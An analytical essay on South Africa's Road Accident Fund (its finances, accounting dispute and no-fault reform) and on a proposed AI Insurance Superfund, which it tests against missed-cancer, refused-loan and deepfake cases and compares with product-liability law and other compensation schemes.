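- General damages are always a lump sum. A doctor must first classify the injury as serious, for example because it has permanently impaired the person by at least 30 per cent under a standard medical guide.

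A claimant normally has three years from the accident to submit a claim, although this period does not run while the claimant is a child. After submitting the claim, she must usually wait 120 days before suing the fund.

### Why victims can rarely sue the driver

Section 21 abolishes claims for injury or death against the driver, the owner and the driver's employer. Before August 2008, a victim could sue the driver for losses that the fund did not cover. The Law Society of South Africa challenged the change, but in 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld both section 21 and the limit on earnings. It struck down a tariff that tied medical payments to public hospital prices, because it would not have paid for the care that the most badly injured people needed.

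Section 21 has two exceptions. People who suffer shock because of someone else's accident can still sue the driver. So can any victim if the fund "is unable to pay", a phrase the Act does not define. A late payment probably does not count, but if the fund stopped paying, drivers could face claims they had never insured against.

Under section 25, the fund can already recover what it paid out from a driver whose drunkenness was the sole cause of an accident, or from one who had no licence.

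### When nobody can identify the driver

Section 17(1)(b) covers accidents in which nobody can identify either the driver or the owner. This is the closest the Act comes to the Superfund's purpose of compensating people when liability is hard to determine. Claimants do not have to identify the person responsible, but they must still prove that this person was negligent.

If a car jumps a red light, hits a cyclist and drives away, the cyclist can prove negligence without knowing the driver's name, as long as a witness saw the light. But if a passer-by finds him unconscious beside an empty road, he may be unable to show that a car was involved, let alone that its driver was negligent.

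When the driver is unknown, the fund also cannot ask them for another version of events, which makes false claims easier. The regulations therefore give claimants only two years to submit these claims. They once also required physical contact between the unknown vehicle and the victim or the victim's vehicle. The Supreme Court of Appeal struck that rule down in 2003, so a motorist forced off the road by an unknown driver can claim even if the cars never touched.

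### Self-driving cars

Lawyers have asked whether the fund would cover accidents involving self-driving cars. If a person is supposed to watch the road and fails to brake, the ordinary rules apply, because section 20 treats the person in control of a vehicle as its driver. The rules are harder to apply when nobody in the car is in control.

The victim could then argue that the owner was negligent, perhaps for ignoring a safety update. If the owner was not negligent and the manufacturer's software was faulty, the fund would probably owe nothing, because section 19(a) excludes losses for which neither the driver nor the owner would have been liable. The victim could sue the manufacturer, which section 21 does not protect. The Consumer Protection Act of 2008 generally makes producers liable for harm from defective goods without proof of negligence.

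The answer could change if the manufacturer kept the cars and ran them as taxis. As the owner, it could argue that section 21 protected it from claims and that the fund should pay for its negligence. If the cars were electric, it would have paid no fuel levy on them.

### A claim with numbers

Suppose that in August 2019 a driver turned across the path of a motorcyclist and broke her leg. She earned R240,000 a year, which was below the limit at the time, and could not work for 18 months. A doctor classified the injury as serious. The court found the driver negligent but held the motorcyclist 20 per cent responsible because she was speeding. Under the Apportionment of Damages Act of 1956, a court can reduce damages to reflect the claimant's fault.

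| Loss | Full amount | After the 20 per cent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Past medical bills | R90,000 | R72,000 |
| Earnings lost over 18 months | R360,000 | R288,000 |
| Lower earnings in future | R150,000 | R120,000 |
| General damages | R400,000 | R320,000 |
| Total | R1,000,000 | R800,000 |

The fund would also pay 80 per cent of her future medical bills for the injury. If the doctor had not classified the injury as serious, she would have lost the general damages and received R480,000. If she had not proved that the driver was negligent, she would have received nothing.

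Section 21 bars her from suing the driver for the missing R200,000, but she can still sue him for the damage to her motorcycle because the section covers only injury and death.

### Income, claims and the backlog

The fund receives tens of billions of rand a year but spends more than it receives. The 2024/25 figures come from Currency's *RAF pothole*, except the deficit, which comes from Daily Investor's *State-owned fund that owes South Africans R40 billion is technically insolvent*. The 2025/26 figures come from the National Treasury and may use slightly different definitions.

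| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel levy | R50.07 billion | R46.5 billion |
| Claims | R46.9 billion | R43.3 billion (all transfers) |
| Deficit | R2.32 billion | R1.2 billion |

Levy income in 2025/26 was 15 per cent below the budgeted R55 billion. The smaller deficit is not much of an improvement, because the fund also spent R6.3 billion less than planned while people were waiting for payment.

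At the end of 2024/25 the fund had a backlog of R40.4 billion. More recent figures cover only claims for which someone has requested payment. Moonstone's *RAF pays R8.9bn in quarter, but payment queue grows* reports that these claims rose from R18.56 billion to R22.18 billion between April and June 2026. The fund paid R8.95 billion in those three months, 54 per cent more than a year earlier, but received requests for another R12.57 billion.

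The number of unresolved claims appears to have fallen. GroundUp's *Anti-corruption watchdog blames politicians for dire state of Road Accident Fund* put it at over 440,000 in March 2025, and the fund reported 301,203 open claims in June 2026. But the fund had also been rejecting many claims that did not comply with a form it introduced in 2022. The Supreme Court of Appeal set the form aside in April 2026, and Moonstone's *RAF faces surge of almost 160 000 claims after SCA ruling* reports that the fund expected almost 160,000 claims to return, in addition to its other new claims. Added to the open claims, the returning claims would bring the total back above 440,000.

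### How to count the liabilities

The backlog is a small part of what the fund will eventually have to pay. In 2021 the fund changed its accounting standard, and its reported liabilities fell from about R327 billion to R34 billion, although it still owed injured people as much as before.

South African public entities must use an accounting standard known as GRAP, but the fund chose IPSAS 42, an international standard for social benefits. The two differ on when a debt should appear in the accounts. If a crash happens in 2021, the victim claims in 2022 and a court makes an award in 2025, GRAP requires the fund to estimate the cost from 2021, because the accident has already created the obligation. Using IPSAS 42, the fund recorded such debts much later in the process.

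The Auditor-General had the better argument. IPSAS 42 makes sense for a state pension, because the government does not yet owe a 30-year-old her pension and she may never reach the age to collect it. But a crash victim has already suffered the loss, even if nobody has calculated it. The High Court found that the fund had changed standards without the Accounting Standards Board's approval.

The fund tried to appeal and failed twice. Moonstone's *RAF inquiry* quotes the Treasury official Lindy Bodewig telling MPs that the fund's ability to keep operating was in doubt and that it "made this an accounting problem". The transport minister, Barbara Creecy, dissolved the board in July 2025, partly because of this litigation. An interim board dropped the case, and allAfrica's *Liquidity Challenges Facing the Road Accident Fund Concern the Portfolio Committee* (2026) confirms the decision to return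 to GRAP.

The Auditor-General then gave the fund an unqualified opinion, after three adverse ones in a row. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts present the fund's finances fairly, even if those finances are very poor. Even before the return to GRAP, the fund's liabilities were almost three times its assets. GroundUp reports a Treasury forecast that provisions, mostly for expected claims, would rise from R353 billion in 2023/24, about seven years of levy income, to R423 billion in 2027/28. The fund will not have to pay it all at once, but it has nowhere near that much saved.

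### Legal costs and lump sums

A fault-based system creates a lot of work for lawyers. In the motorcyclist's case, they could argue about who caused the crash, how fast she was going, whether her injury was serious and what she would have earned. Each question may need its own expert.

The fund's payments between April and June 2026 show how much this costs:

| Payment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
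| Lost earnings | R4,831 million | 54% |
| Claimants' legal costs | R2,018 million | 22% |
| General damages | R1,358 million | 15% |
| Medical expenses | R436 million | 5% |
| Lost support | R291 million | 3% |
| The fund's own legal costs | R51 million | 1% |
| Funerals | R4 million | Less than 1% |

The fund spent more than four times as much on claimants' legal costs as on medical expenses. It had earlier argued that its efficiency was improving. Pondoland Times' *Road Accident Fund Reports R1.6 Billion Deficit Amidst Ongoing Financial Challenges* cites the fund's figures, which show the share of money going directly to claimants rising from 66 per cent in 2018/19 to 83 per cent in 2023/24. But legal costs took up 23 per cent of payments in the 2026 quarter, so either that improvement did not last or the fund counted legal costs differently.

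Lump sums add another risk because they cannot be adjusted later. If the fund pays a 30-year-old for a lifetime of lost earnings, it cannot ask for the money back if she returns to work two years later, and she cannot ask for more if she becomes sicker than anyone expected. Regular payments could change with her circumstances, but someone would have to keep checking on her for decades.

### A levy unrelated to the cost of claims

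The fund's income from the levy depends on fuel sales, while the cost of claims depends on accidents, wages and medical prices. More efficient cars reduce that income without reducing the cost of claims. Electric cars are worse for the fund, because their owners buy no fuel but the Act still covers accidents involving them.

The government could raise the levy to match the claims, but this would make transport more expensive for everyone, including people on low incomes who travel by minibus taxi. In October 2026 Creecy rejected the fund's proposal to raise the levy to R3 a litre and ruled out extra government money, according to allAfrica's news briefs. The mismatch between the levy and the claims is also much older than the current management. The fund cites a 1992 commission of inquiry that had already identified it.

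### Management failures

The fund has nevertheless made its position worse. In 2020 it dissolved its panel of private attorneys to save money and gave their work to the Office of the State Attorney, which had far fewer people to do it. When the fund does not defend a case properly, the court can give a default judgment after hearing only the claimant's side. Courts gave default judgments in 1,775 (29 per cent) of the 6,079 cases on the court roll between April and June 2026. Almost all of them were in Pretoria and Johannesburg.

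In February 2026 about 85 per cent of the posts in the fund's legal division were vacant. The acting chief executive, Radikwena Phora, told MPs that about 130 state attorneys had roughly 6,000 matters each. That would total 780,000, far more than the number of open claims, so the estimate is probably too high or includes old files. The fund's target is 600 matters per attorney, which would still be a heavy load.

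Mediation is a promising alternative. The fund completed 252 mediations in the same quarter and settled 191 of them at least partly. But it would need to complete many more to noticeably reduce a backlog of this size.

Four people led the fund between August and December 2025. *RAF inquiry* (Cokayne, 2026) reports that Parliament's public accounts committee planned to recommend criminal charges and the recovery of money, but that concerns about incompetence "dwarfed" those about corruption. The committee also wanted a full rethink of the fund. A rethink seems right, because better managers could reduce default judgments and pay people sooner, but they could not make fuel sales grow as fast as the cost of injuries.

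### The no-fault alternative

The government has wanted to replace the fund for years. Its early draft of the Road Accident Benefit Scheme Bill proposed "a set of defined benefits on a no-fault basis". Injured people would no longer have to prove negligence, but they would lose general damages and their remaining rights to sue drivers.

Under such a scheme, the motorcyclist would lose the R400,000 for pain and disability. Her speeding would no longer reduce her other benefits, but the scheme could set them below her actual losses. The driver who hit a tree would gain the most, because he currently receives no benefits. A no-fault scheme could also cover victims of self-driving cars without anyone having to decide who was driving.

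The scheme would save some legal costs but pay more people, so whether it would be cheaper depends mainly on the size of the benefits. Lawyers would still have work, because people would dispute how badly they were injured and whether they could return to their jobs.

The government introduced the bill in 2017, and Parliament rejected it in 2020 after opponents objected to the limits on benefits and the loss of common-law rights. The transport department then tried to change the existing fund through an amendment bill, which the government published in draft in 2023. That bill used the term "social benefits", as IPSAS 42 does, so it could have strengthened the fund's case for its preferred accounting standard.

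The 2023 bill kept fault as a test for compensation and made it harsher. Its definition of a victim excluded people who had caused the accident through their own negligence, but did not cover cases where two people shared the blame. If a court had decided that the motorcyclist's speeding helped cause the crash, she might have lost her whole claim instead of 20 per cent of it. Lawyers for claimants also objected that the bill would end general damages and exclude many foreigners.

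The government abandoned the amendment bill in June 2025 and revived the no-fault scheme. By August 2026 the new bill was nearly complete, but the government was still finishing an analysis of its costs and benefits. Creecy wants the law to include a clear schedule of benefits, which would make costs easier to predict.

South African actuaries have recommended a hybrid system. In one common form, used in the Australian state of Victoria, everyone injured on the roads can receive basic benefits, and people with serious injuries can also sue a negligent driver for more. Such a system would protect the driver who hit a tree from destitution without taking away the motorcyclist's right to general damages. But South Africa would have to restore the right to sue that section 21 removed, and drivers would need insurance to pay those claims. The government is considering third-party insurance as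 part of its review, although poorer drivers might struggle to afford the premiums.

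## The AI Insurance Superfund

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wanted the AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI, much as the Road Accident Fund compensates crash victims.

### Four passages in the draft

The department described the Superfund in four short passages. Under section 4.6(e), it would "compensate individuals or entities harmed by AI-driven outcomes" and provide a safety net "in cases where liability is difficult to determine". Section 9.3.1.1 has almost the same wording, and sections 7.3(e) and 9.3.1 contain shorter versions.

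The small differences between the passages would have mattered to claimants:

- **Who could claim.** Section 4.6(e) includes "entities", so a company could claim. Section 7.3(e) mentions only "affected individuals".
- **What they could claim for.** Section 9.3.1 covers damage from "AI-based decisions", which is narrower than "AI-driven outcomes". A deepfake is an outcome of AI, but a person decided to make it.
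- **How much they could expect.** A "safety net" might pay only part of a loss, whereas section 9.3.1 describes the fund as a "guarantee of compensation".

None of the passages specifies who would pay into the fund, who would run it or whether victims could still sue. Section 4.4, on the policy's resources, includes money for data centres, startups and research but none for compensation. DLA Piper asked who would finance the Superfund and suggested "presumably, the taxpayer", despite the strain on public finances. *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?* (Schutters, 2026) called the Superfund the draft's most anomalous proposal, legally and structurally.

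The phrase "difficult to determine" is also unclear. It could cover cases where nobody knows who caused the harm, where the possible culprits are known but blame each other, or where it is known who made the decision but not whether it was unlawful. A fund would need different rules for each.

The draft would have required organisations to name someone accountable for their AI. A victim would then have known whom to approach, but the requirement would not have settled who was legally liable.

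### Suing for harm under the law of delict

South Africans can already sue for harm involving AI under the law of delict, which covers civil wrongs. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Law of Delict* (2024) lists the five things a claimant must prove: conduct, wrongfulness, fault, causation and harm.

Suppose a private hospital X-rays a man's lungs. Its software marks the image as clear and the radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds advanced cancer and sees that the tumour was visible on the first image. The hospital blames the software. The vendor says the hospital used an old scanner that the software did not support.

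Conduct and harm are easy to prove here, because people chose and used the software and the man is ill. Courts also readily treat carelessly causing bodily injury as wrongful. They are more cautious about purely financial losses, where a claimant must show that the law should impose a duty to prevent the loss.

To prove fault, the man would usually have to show that a reasonable radiologist or hospital would have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa* argues that a doctor can hardly anticipate errors that even the developers may not notice. This is true of an obscure software flaw, but any radiologist knows that software can miss tumours. If his radiologist barely looked at the image, the man might have a good case without knowing anything about the software.

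Causation is harder to prove. He must show that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better result, as he would in a case without AI. It may also be unclear which system caused the harm, because the scanner, the program that processed the image and the program that read it might all have contributed. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* warns that it may be impossible to attribute fault when several systems work together.

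The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work, but software is not an employee. Meyer (2024), in *Civil Liability for Delicts Caused by Emerging Digital Technology*, considers a much older rule, the *actio de pauperie*. It makes the owner of a domestic animal pay for harm the animal causes by behaving contrary to the nature of its kind, as when a placid dog bites a visitor without provocation, even if the owner was not negligent. Meyer thinks the rule could possibly apply to AI, but a court would have to decide what counts as natural behaviour for a cancer detector. She recommends adapting the European Union's liability rules instead.

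### Section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act

The man may have a better claim under consumer law. Section 61 of the *Consumer Protection Act, 2008* (Acts Online) makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for harm from unsafe or defective goods, whether or not they were negligent. The Act's definition of goods includes software. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that some countries' product liability laws may not cover software on its own.

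Patients count as consumers, according to *Patients as consumers of health care in South Africa*. The hospital also counts as a supplier of the software, because section 61 covers businesses that use goods while providing a service. If both the hospital and the vendor are liable, the man can recover the full amount from either and leave them to settle their shares. If the vendor is abroad, the man can claim from the importer.

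South African law already partly addresses the problem of companies blaming each other, but the claimant must first prove that something was wrong with the product. According to *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology*, well-trained AI probably wouldn't count as "unsafe", because the Act's definition requires an extreme risk. The claimant could also argue that the software had a defect, but the defect must be material.

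A program that misses 8 tumours in every 100 may still be an excellent product if radiologists working alone miss 12. A court could reasonably find no defect in it, and a patient whose tumour it missed would then receive nothing under section 61.

The Act also allows several defences. A distributor or retailer can avoid liability if nobody could reasonably expect it to have found the fault. A supplier can argue that the fault did not exist when it supplied the product, which could cause disputes about software that changes after installation. Donnelly (2022), in *First Do No Harm*, proposes that South Africa consider a separate law for medical AI, with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

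Section 61 is of little use for other kinds of AI harm. It covers financial loss only when the loss results from death, injury, illness or property damage, so a refused loan almost certainly falls outside it. In *Eskom v Halstead-Cleak* (2016), the Supreme Court of Appeal also held that the section protects only consumers. The claimant, a cyclist injured by a low-hanging power line, had not been buying electricity from Eskom at the time. Someone shown in a deepfake would have the same problem, because they are not a customer of the company that made the software.

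### How the Superfund differed from its model

The Superfund might have had to cover anything from a wrong diagnosis to a bad investment, whereas the Road Accident Fund covers only road accidents.

| | Road Accident Fund | Superfund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays in? | Motorists, when they buy fuel | Not specified |
| What event leads to a claim? | A road accident | An "AI-driven outcome", which the victim may not notice |
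| Which harms count? | Injury and death | Not specified, so possibly lost money or reputation too |
| Who can claim? | Injured people and the dependants of those who died | Individuals, and possibly companies |
| Must someone be at fault? | Yes, a driver or owner | Not specified |
| Can victims still sue the wrongdoer? | Usually not | Not specified |

A levy on AI would be harder to design than a levy on fuel. The state could tax AI sales, but AI is often one feature of a phone or an accounting program, and someone would have to decide how much of the price was for AI. A levy on computing power would be simpler but have little to do with harm. A university studying the weather might pay more than a lender with a small, unfair credit model. Foreign suppliers would be less of an obstacle, because South Africa already collects value-added tax from foreign companies that sell electronic services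 to its residents. But many AI models are free to download, so there is no sale to tax.

Letting companies claim would also change the fund's purpose. If a trading firm lost R300 million because its software misread the market, its claim could use up money meant for hundreds of patients. The firm could have bought insurance or negotiated a better contract with its supplier. Very small businesses have little bargaining power, so there is a reasonable case for including them, but not for covering every "entity".

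If the department had copied the rule on fault, the Superfund would not have helped many of the people it was meant for. The man with cancer might be unable to prove negligence no matter who pays the claim. If the department had copied the ban on suing, victims would have lost their claims against some of the world's richest companies in exchange for an unspecified payment.

### Testing the Superfund on the missed cancer

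The man whose cancer was missed is the strongest example in favour of a compensation fund. He is seriously ill, needs money quickly and cannot easily find out whether the hospital or the AI vendor made the mistake.

The Superfund could have asked several independent radiologists to examine the old X-ray among others, without telling them which one was in dispute. If most of them had seen the tumour, the fund could have accepted that the hospital should have found it. Another specialist would have estimated how much the delay had harmed the patient. The fund could then have paid his extra medical bills and lost income up to an annual limit, without anyone having to explain how the software worked.

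Afterwards, the fund could try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, and it would be better placed to do so than one patient. If hospitals across the country reported similar misses, the software would be the likely cause, but if only this hospital did, investigators could start with its scanner.

Australia has considered a similar approach for self-driving cars. In 2019, its transport ministers agreed that existing injury schemes should cover crashes caused by automated driving systems and be able to claim the money back from the party at fault. The National Transport Commission's *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* (2019) explains that insurers would need access to the vehicle's data to recover the money. The South African fund would have needed a similar right to see software records.

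The ministers also agreed that people injured by an automated vehicle should be no better or worse off than people injured by a human driver. A fund for AI alone would break this principle in medicine. If a radiologist working without software had missed the same tumour, the man could not claim from the fund and would have to prove negligence. Treating two patients with the same illness so differently is hard to justify. A fund for all serious medical injuries would be fairer, though much more expensive.

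### Testing it on the refused loan

The woman whose bank wrongly refused her an R80,000 loan has a smaller loss. If she borrows the money from another lender and repays it over two years at 26 per cent interest instead of 18 per cent, she pays about R7,600 more. Investigating her claim could cost the Superfund more than that.

She also knows who refused her, and the bank can test whether the false entry in her credit record caused the refusal by correcting the entry and running the same model again to see if it approves her. The effect of her maternity leave is harder to test, because removing employment gaps from the model could change how it treats everything else.

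She could sue under section 99 of POPIA, which allows a court to award damages for unlawful use of personal information even if nobody was negligent. The award can cover distress as well as financial loss. The credit bureau might be liable if it had not taken reasonable steps to keep her record accurate, and the bank if it broke the rules on automated decisions. EBnet's *Liability in the age of AI* warns companies that breaking those rules could lead to claims.

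Her main difficulty is that a court case would cost far more than R7,600. An ombud that could award small sums would help her more than the Superfund would. Kgoale and Odeku find in *An analysis of legal accountability for artificial intelligence systems* that the laws on AI in finance are fragmented and inadequate, but a compensation fund would not change those laws.

### Testing it on the deepfake

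Suppose an anonymous account posts a fake video of a teacher insulting her pupils. The school suspends her, and she loses two months' pay before she can prove the video is fake.

The law on fake images is fairly clear. In *Le Roux v Dey* (2011), the Constitutional Court ordered schoolboys who had pasted the faces of their principal and deputy principal onto a picture of two naked men to apologise and pay the deputy principal R25,000. The teacher would have a similar claim if she could find the person who made the video. Her difficulty is identifying that person, not determining liability, so under a strict reading of section 4.6(e), the Superfund might not have covered her.

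The Citizen gave a deepfake and an unfairly refused loan as examples of harm for which the state wanted a remedy. Both suit the Superfund less well than the missed cancer. A deepfake claim would also be easy to fake. A dishonest person could make a deepfake of himself, post it from a new account and ask the fund for compensation. The fund would find it difficult to disprove his story without finding the account's owner.

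A quick way to remove the video and identify the account would help the teacher more. Webber Wentzel's *AI and insurance* mentions Danish plans to use copyright to protect people's likenesses from deepfakes. Such a right could make it easier to demand removal, but she would still need to find the culprit to claim damages.

The three cases need different rules:

| Choice | Missed cancer | Refused loan | Deepfake |
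|---|---|---|---|
| Who should pay in? | Hospitals and vendors of medical AI | Lenders and credit bureaus | Perhaps platforms and companies that sell image software |
| Which harm should count? | Injury, medical costs and lost income | Extra interest | Lost income, and perhaps damage to reputation |
| What should the victim prove? | That experts would have seen the tumour and the delay caused harm | That the error changed the decision | That the video is fake and someone else made it |
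| What limit would suit? | An annual limit on lost income, with medical care paid as needed | A small fixed maximum | A modest fixed amount |
| Could the fund recover the money? | Often, from the hospital, the vendor or both | Usually, from the bank or bureau | Rarely |

### How many claims a levy could support

The cost of the Superfund would have depended mostly on how many people could claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies sell R40 billion of AI products and services in South Africa each year, the average payment is R150,000, and running costs add 20 per cent. The levy rate is the total cost divided by sales.

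| Successful claims a year | Payments | Total with running costs | Levy on AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | R300 million | R360 million | 0.9% |
| 20,000 | R3 billion | R3.6 billion | 9% |
| 100,000 | R15 billion | R18 billion | 45% |

A business might hardly notice a levy of 0.9 per cent, but 45 per cent would drive many customers to free models or suppliers that avoided the levy. Sales would then fall, and the rate would have to rise further to cover the same claims. A limit on payments that cut the average to R75,000 would halve every rate in the table.

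Small claims can also add up. If several banks used the same faulty credit model and it wrongly refused 60,000 people, who lost an average of R7,600 each, the fund would owe R456 million. Covering that and the fund's running costs would require a levy of about 1.4 per cent.

The department would have had to decide which harms the fund covered before it could calculate a realistic rate. The number of claims might have ranged from a few hundred, if the fund covered only serious injuries, to more than the Road Accident Fund receives, if it covered every unfair decision.

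### Paying victims without rewarding carelessness

The main argument for the Superfund is that victims would get paid while companies continued to develop useful products. A patient harmed by diagnostic software would not have to spend years in court. A small South African company could sell such software without fearing that one lawsuit would bankrupt it, and hospitals might be more willing to try it.

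Ordinary insurance may not do this reliably. In *AI and insurance*, Jackson and Durman, two lawyers at Bowmans, explain that AI losses can fall between existing types of cover. Cyber insurance typically covers hacking and data breaches, professional indemnity insurance negligent advice, and product liability insurance defective goods. Software can cause a loss without a hacker, a human error or an ordinary defect, even when it works exactly as its designers intended. They say insurers are starting to offer combined policies and some are considering separate AI cover.

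Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Insurers are cautious partly because many customers can use the same model. House fires are usually insurable because they rarely happen everywhere on the same day, but one bad software update could harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once.

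A state fund would not eliminate that risk. South Africa saw this with Sasria, the state-owned company that insures property against riots, a risk that private insurers avoid. After the unrest of July 2021, claims far exceeded what Sasria could pay, and the government gave it more than R20 billion. The Superfund would have needed a limit on payments for any single failure, or a clear commitment from the Treasury to cover claims the fund could not pay.

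Compensation from a common fund can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If a vendor pays the same levy whether or not it tests its software, and victims cannot sue it, skipping the tests saves money. Careful companies would then pay for careless ones. Australian general insurers have made a similar complaint about the Compensation Scheme of Last Resort, which pays people when financial firms fail to pay the compensation they owe. They objected to contributing to a A$47.3 million special levy because the scheme does not cover complaints about their industry, according to Insurance News' *Industry on hook for compo scheme funding shortfall*.

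One reply is that the Superfund could charge riskier companies more. South Africa's Compensation Fund, which pays workers injured on the job, already charges employers according to the risks of their industry. Workers do not have to prove negligence, and they generally cannot sue their employer. The Compensation Fund would have been a better model for the Superfund than the Road Accident Fund, although it has also been poorly administered.

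Risk-based levies need data, and far less exists for AI than for mining or construction. The fund could have started with broad categories, such as a higher rate for diagnostic software than for translation, and adjusted them as claims arrived. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the state insure AI developers against catastrophes and charge fees based on estimates of their risk. Those estimates would be uncertain, but even fees that roughly tracked risk would give companies some reason to be careful.

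Recovery rights also preserve the incentive, because a careless vendor still has something to lose if the fund can demand its money back. However, the fund would have to prove its case, and with too few lawyers it would recover little. It would make sense to keep both measures, because levies can influence every company and recovery can punish the worst ones.

### Was the idea unheard of?

The European Parliament had suggested a similar fund nine years before The Citizen called the Superfund "something unheard of". In a February 2017 resolution on robots, which Meyer's article also cites, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, backed by a compensation fund that would pay for damage the insurance did not cover.

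The European Parliament considered several questions that the South African department left open. It asked whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether owners should pay once or throughout the robot's life. It also suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users might have limited liability if they contributed to a fund. Its resolution was not binding, and the Commission did not propose such a fund. By October 2020, Parliament itself had rejected filling gaps in insurance with an EU-level fund paid for with public money.

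The Superfund was therefore unusual but not new. No country appears to have created a general fund for AI harm, so the department would still have had no working example to copy.

South African lawyers were cautious about the proposal and the other new bodies. Polity's *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026) describes the institutional design as ambitious, "perhaps overly so". Daily Investor reports Burger-Smidt's warning that so many institutions could fragment regulation. The South African Insurance Association had commented on the 2024 policy framework, but the department did not say whether insurers supported a fund or would have helped run it.

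### A vaccine fund as an alternative model

A levy-funded scheme that covers a narrow risk can compensate people without requiring them to prove negligence. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has done this since 1988 for people injured by certain vaccines.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents, so a dose of vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each must appear after vaccination. If someone's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the evidence shows another cause. People with other injuries must prove that the vaccine caused them. Congress limited payments for pain and suffering to $250,000.

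Victims must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. They can reject its decision and go to court, although the US Supreme Court has ruled out claims that a vaccine's design was defective. The programme still has disputes and delays, but its tax has raised more than the programme has paid out.

Medical AI is the closest match. The fund could charge a levy on each scan that software reads, since scans are easy to count. To use invented figures again, R10 on each of 4 million scans would raise R40 million, enough for 40 payments of R1 million before running costs. But doctors could not easily write a table of injuries, because a missed tumour leaves no distinctive sign that software missed it, so the fund would still need experts to examine each case.

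The same method would not work for loans or deepfakes. Nobody could draw up a list of bad credit decisions that AI had presumably caused, and the people who make deepfakes would not register each video and pay a levy.

### Making it easier to prove a defect

The European Union has chosen to make lawsuits easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must change their laws by that date.

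Under the directive, once someone like the man with cancer had presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court could order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and he had shown that the defect or link was likely. The vendor could still try to disprove the presumption.

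Companies would still have a reason to make safer products, because the liable company would pay. But the man would still need a lawyer, and a good program that made an unlucky mistake might not count as defective. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help the woman who was refused a loan. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Meyer recommended that South Africa follow the European model, including that proposal, so the recommendation is now partly out of date.

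Other countries are also examining whether general consumer law is enough. *Product Liability for AI Systems* (2026) studies how far Australia's rules on defective goods apply to AI, following a Treasury review in October 2025.

Lawsuits and compensation funds can work together. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not funded by public revenue, for people who cannot get paid because no company is liable or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. A South African fund limited to serious injuries in these circumstances would be much smaller than the Superfund, and its costs would be easier to estimate.

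South Africa could adopt the European rules on evidence by amending section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act. The amendment would need no levy or new institution, and it would also help people injured by other complex products. But the trade minister is responsible for that Act, so the communications department could not have led the change on its own.

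## The three-year plan, the cost and the redraft

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies planned to carry out the whole policy, including the seven new bodies, within three financial years. It set out the timetable in the explanatory note at the front of the draft.

### The timetable

The department called its approach "staged". It would deal with the most pressing risks first while working out the rest of the policy.

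- Year 1 (2025/26): finish the policy, publish draft rules for unacceptable risks and start work on national guidelines.
- Year 2 (2026/27): publish the guidelines, apply rules to high-risk AI, publish draft rules for medium and low risks, and adopt strategies for each sector. The department would also begin designing the institutions and secure funding.
- Year 3 (2027/28): implement everything else.

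The government's financial year ends on 31 March, so Year 1 (2025/26) had ended ten days before the draft appeared in the Gazette. On the day of publication, TechCentral mistakenly described 2025/26 as the current financial year. According to SAnews, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, later said that the draft had come out in March, which would have been within Year 1, but the Gazette is dated 10 April.

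Publication in March would still have been too late to meet the timetable, because the public had 60 days to comment. A February note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), had already given a more realistic target of 2026/27 for finishing the policy. The department had probably written its timetable earlier and not updated it.

The table uses the department's own intervals but changes the starting point, first to the April draft and then to the new draft officials are now writing.

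| Step | Explanatory note | Starting from the April 2026 draft | Starting from the new draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the policy | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 at the earliest |
| Apply high-risk rules and begin designing the institutions | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
| Implement everything else | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |

### High-risk rules without an enforcer

The high-risk rules could have taken effect before the Authority existed, so a bank might have had to submit its credit model for a fairness audit when there was nobody to carry it out.

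The department may have expected existing regulators to fill the gap. Baker McKenzie wrote that the government had chosen several sector regulators over a single AI regulator. The firm listed five pillars, one fewer than the published draft, so it may have been describing an earlier version. If the department still favored this model in April, the financial regulators could have applied the first rules to lenders, using standards they already have the power to issue. But this would not have worked for AI that controls a waterworks, because none of the regulators on the department's list supervises water supply.

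The funding plan had a similar problem. Departments usually make their case to the Treasury around the middle of the year, and the finance minister presents the budget the following February. To get money for April 2027, the communications department would have needed a costed proposal during 2026, while it was still deciding what kind of bodies it wanted.

### How South Africa creates a statutory body

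A body with powers over the public needs an Act, and the usual route to one is long:

1. The department assesses the likely costs and benefits. Since 2015, departments have had to submit a socio-economic impact assessment with new policies and bills before Cabinet considers them.
2. The department gets the Treasury's written consent for the new body.
3. Officials draft a bill, the state's law advisers check it, and Cabinet approves it for public comment.
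4. The department revises the bill and Cabinet approves it again. The minister introduces it in Parliament, where committees usually hold hearings before both houses vote.
5. The President signs the Act. Some sections may take effect much later than others.
6. Parliament votes the money. The President or a minister appoints the body's leaders, who then have to find offices and hire staff.

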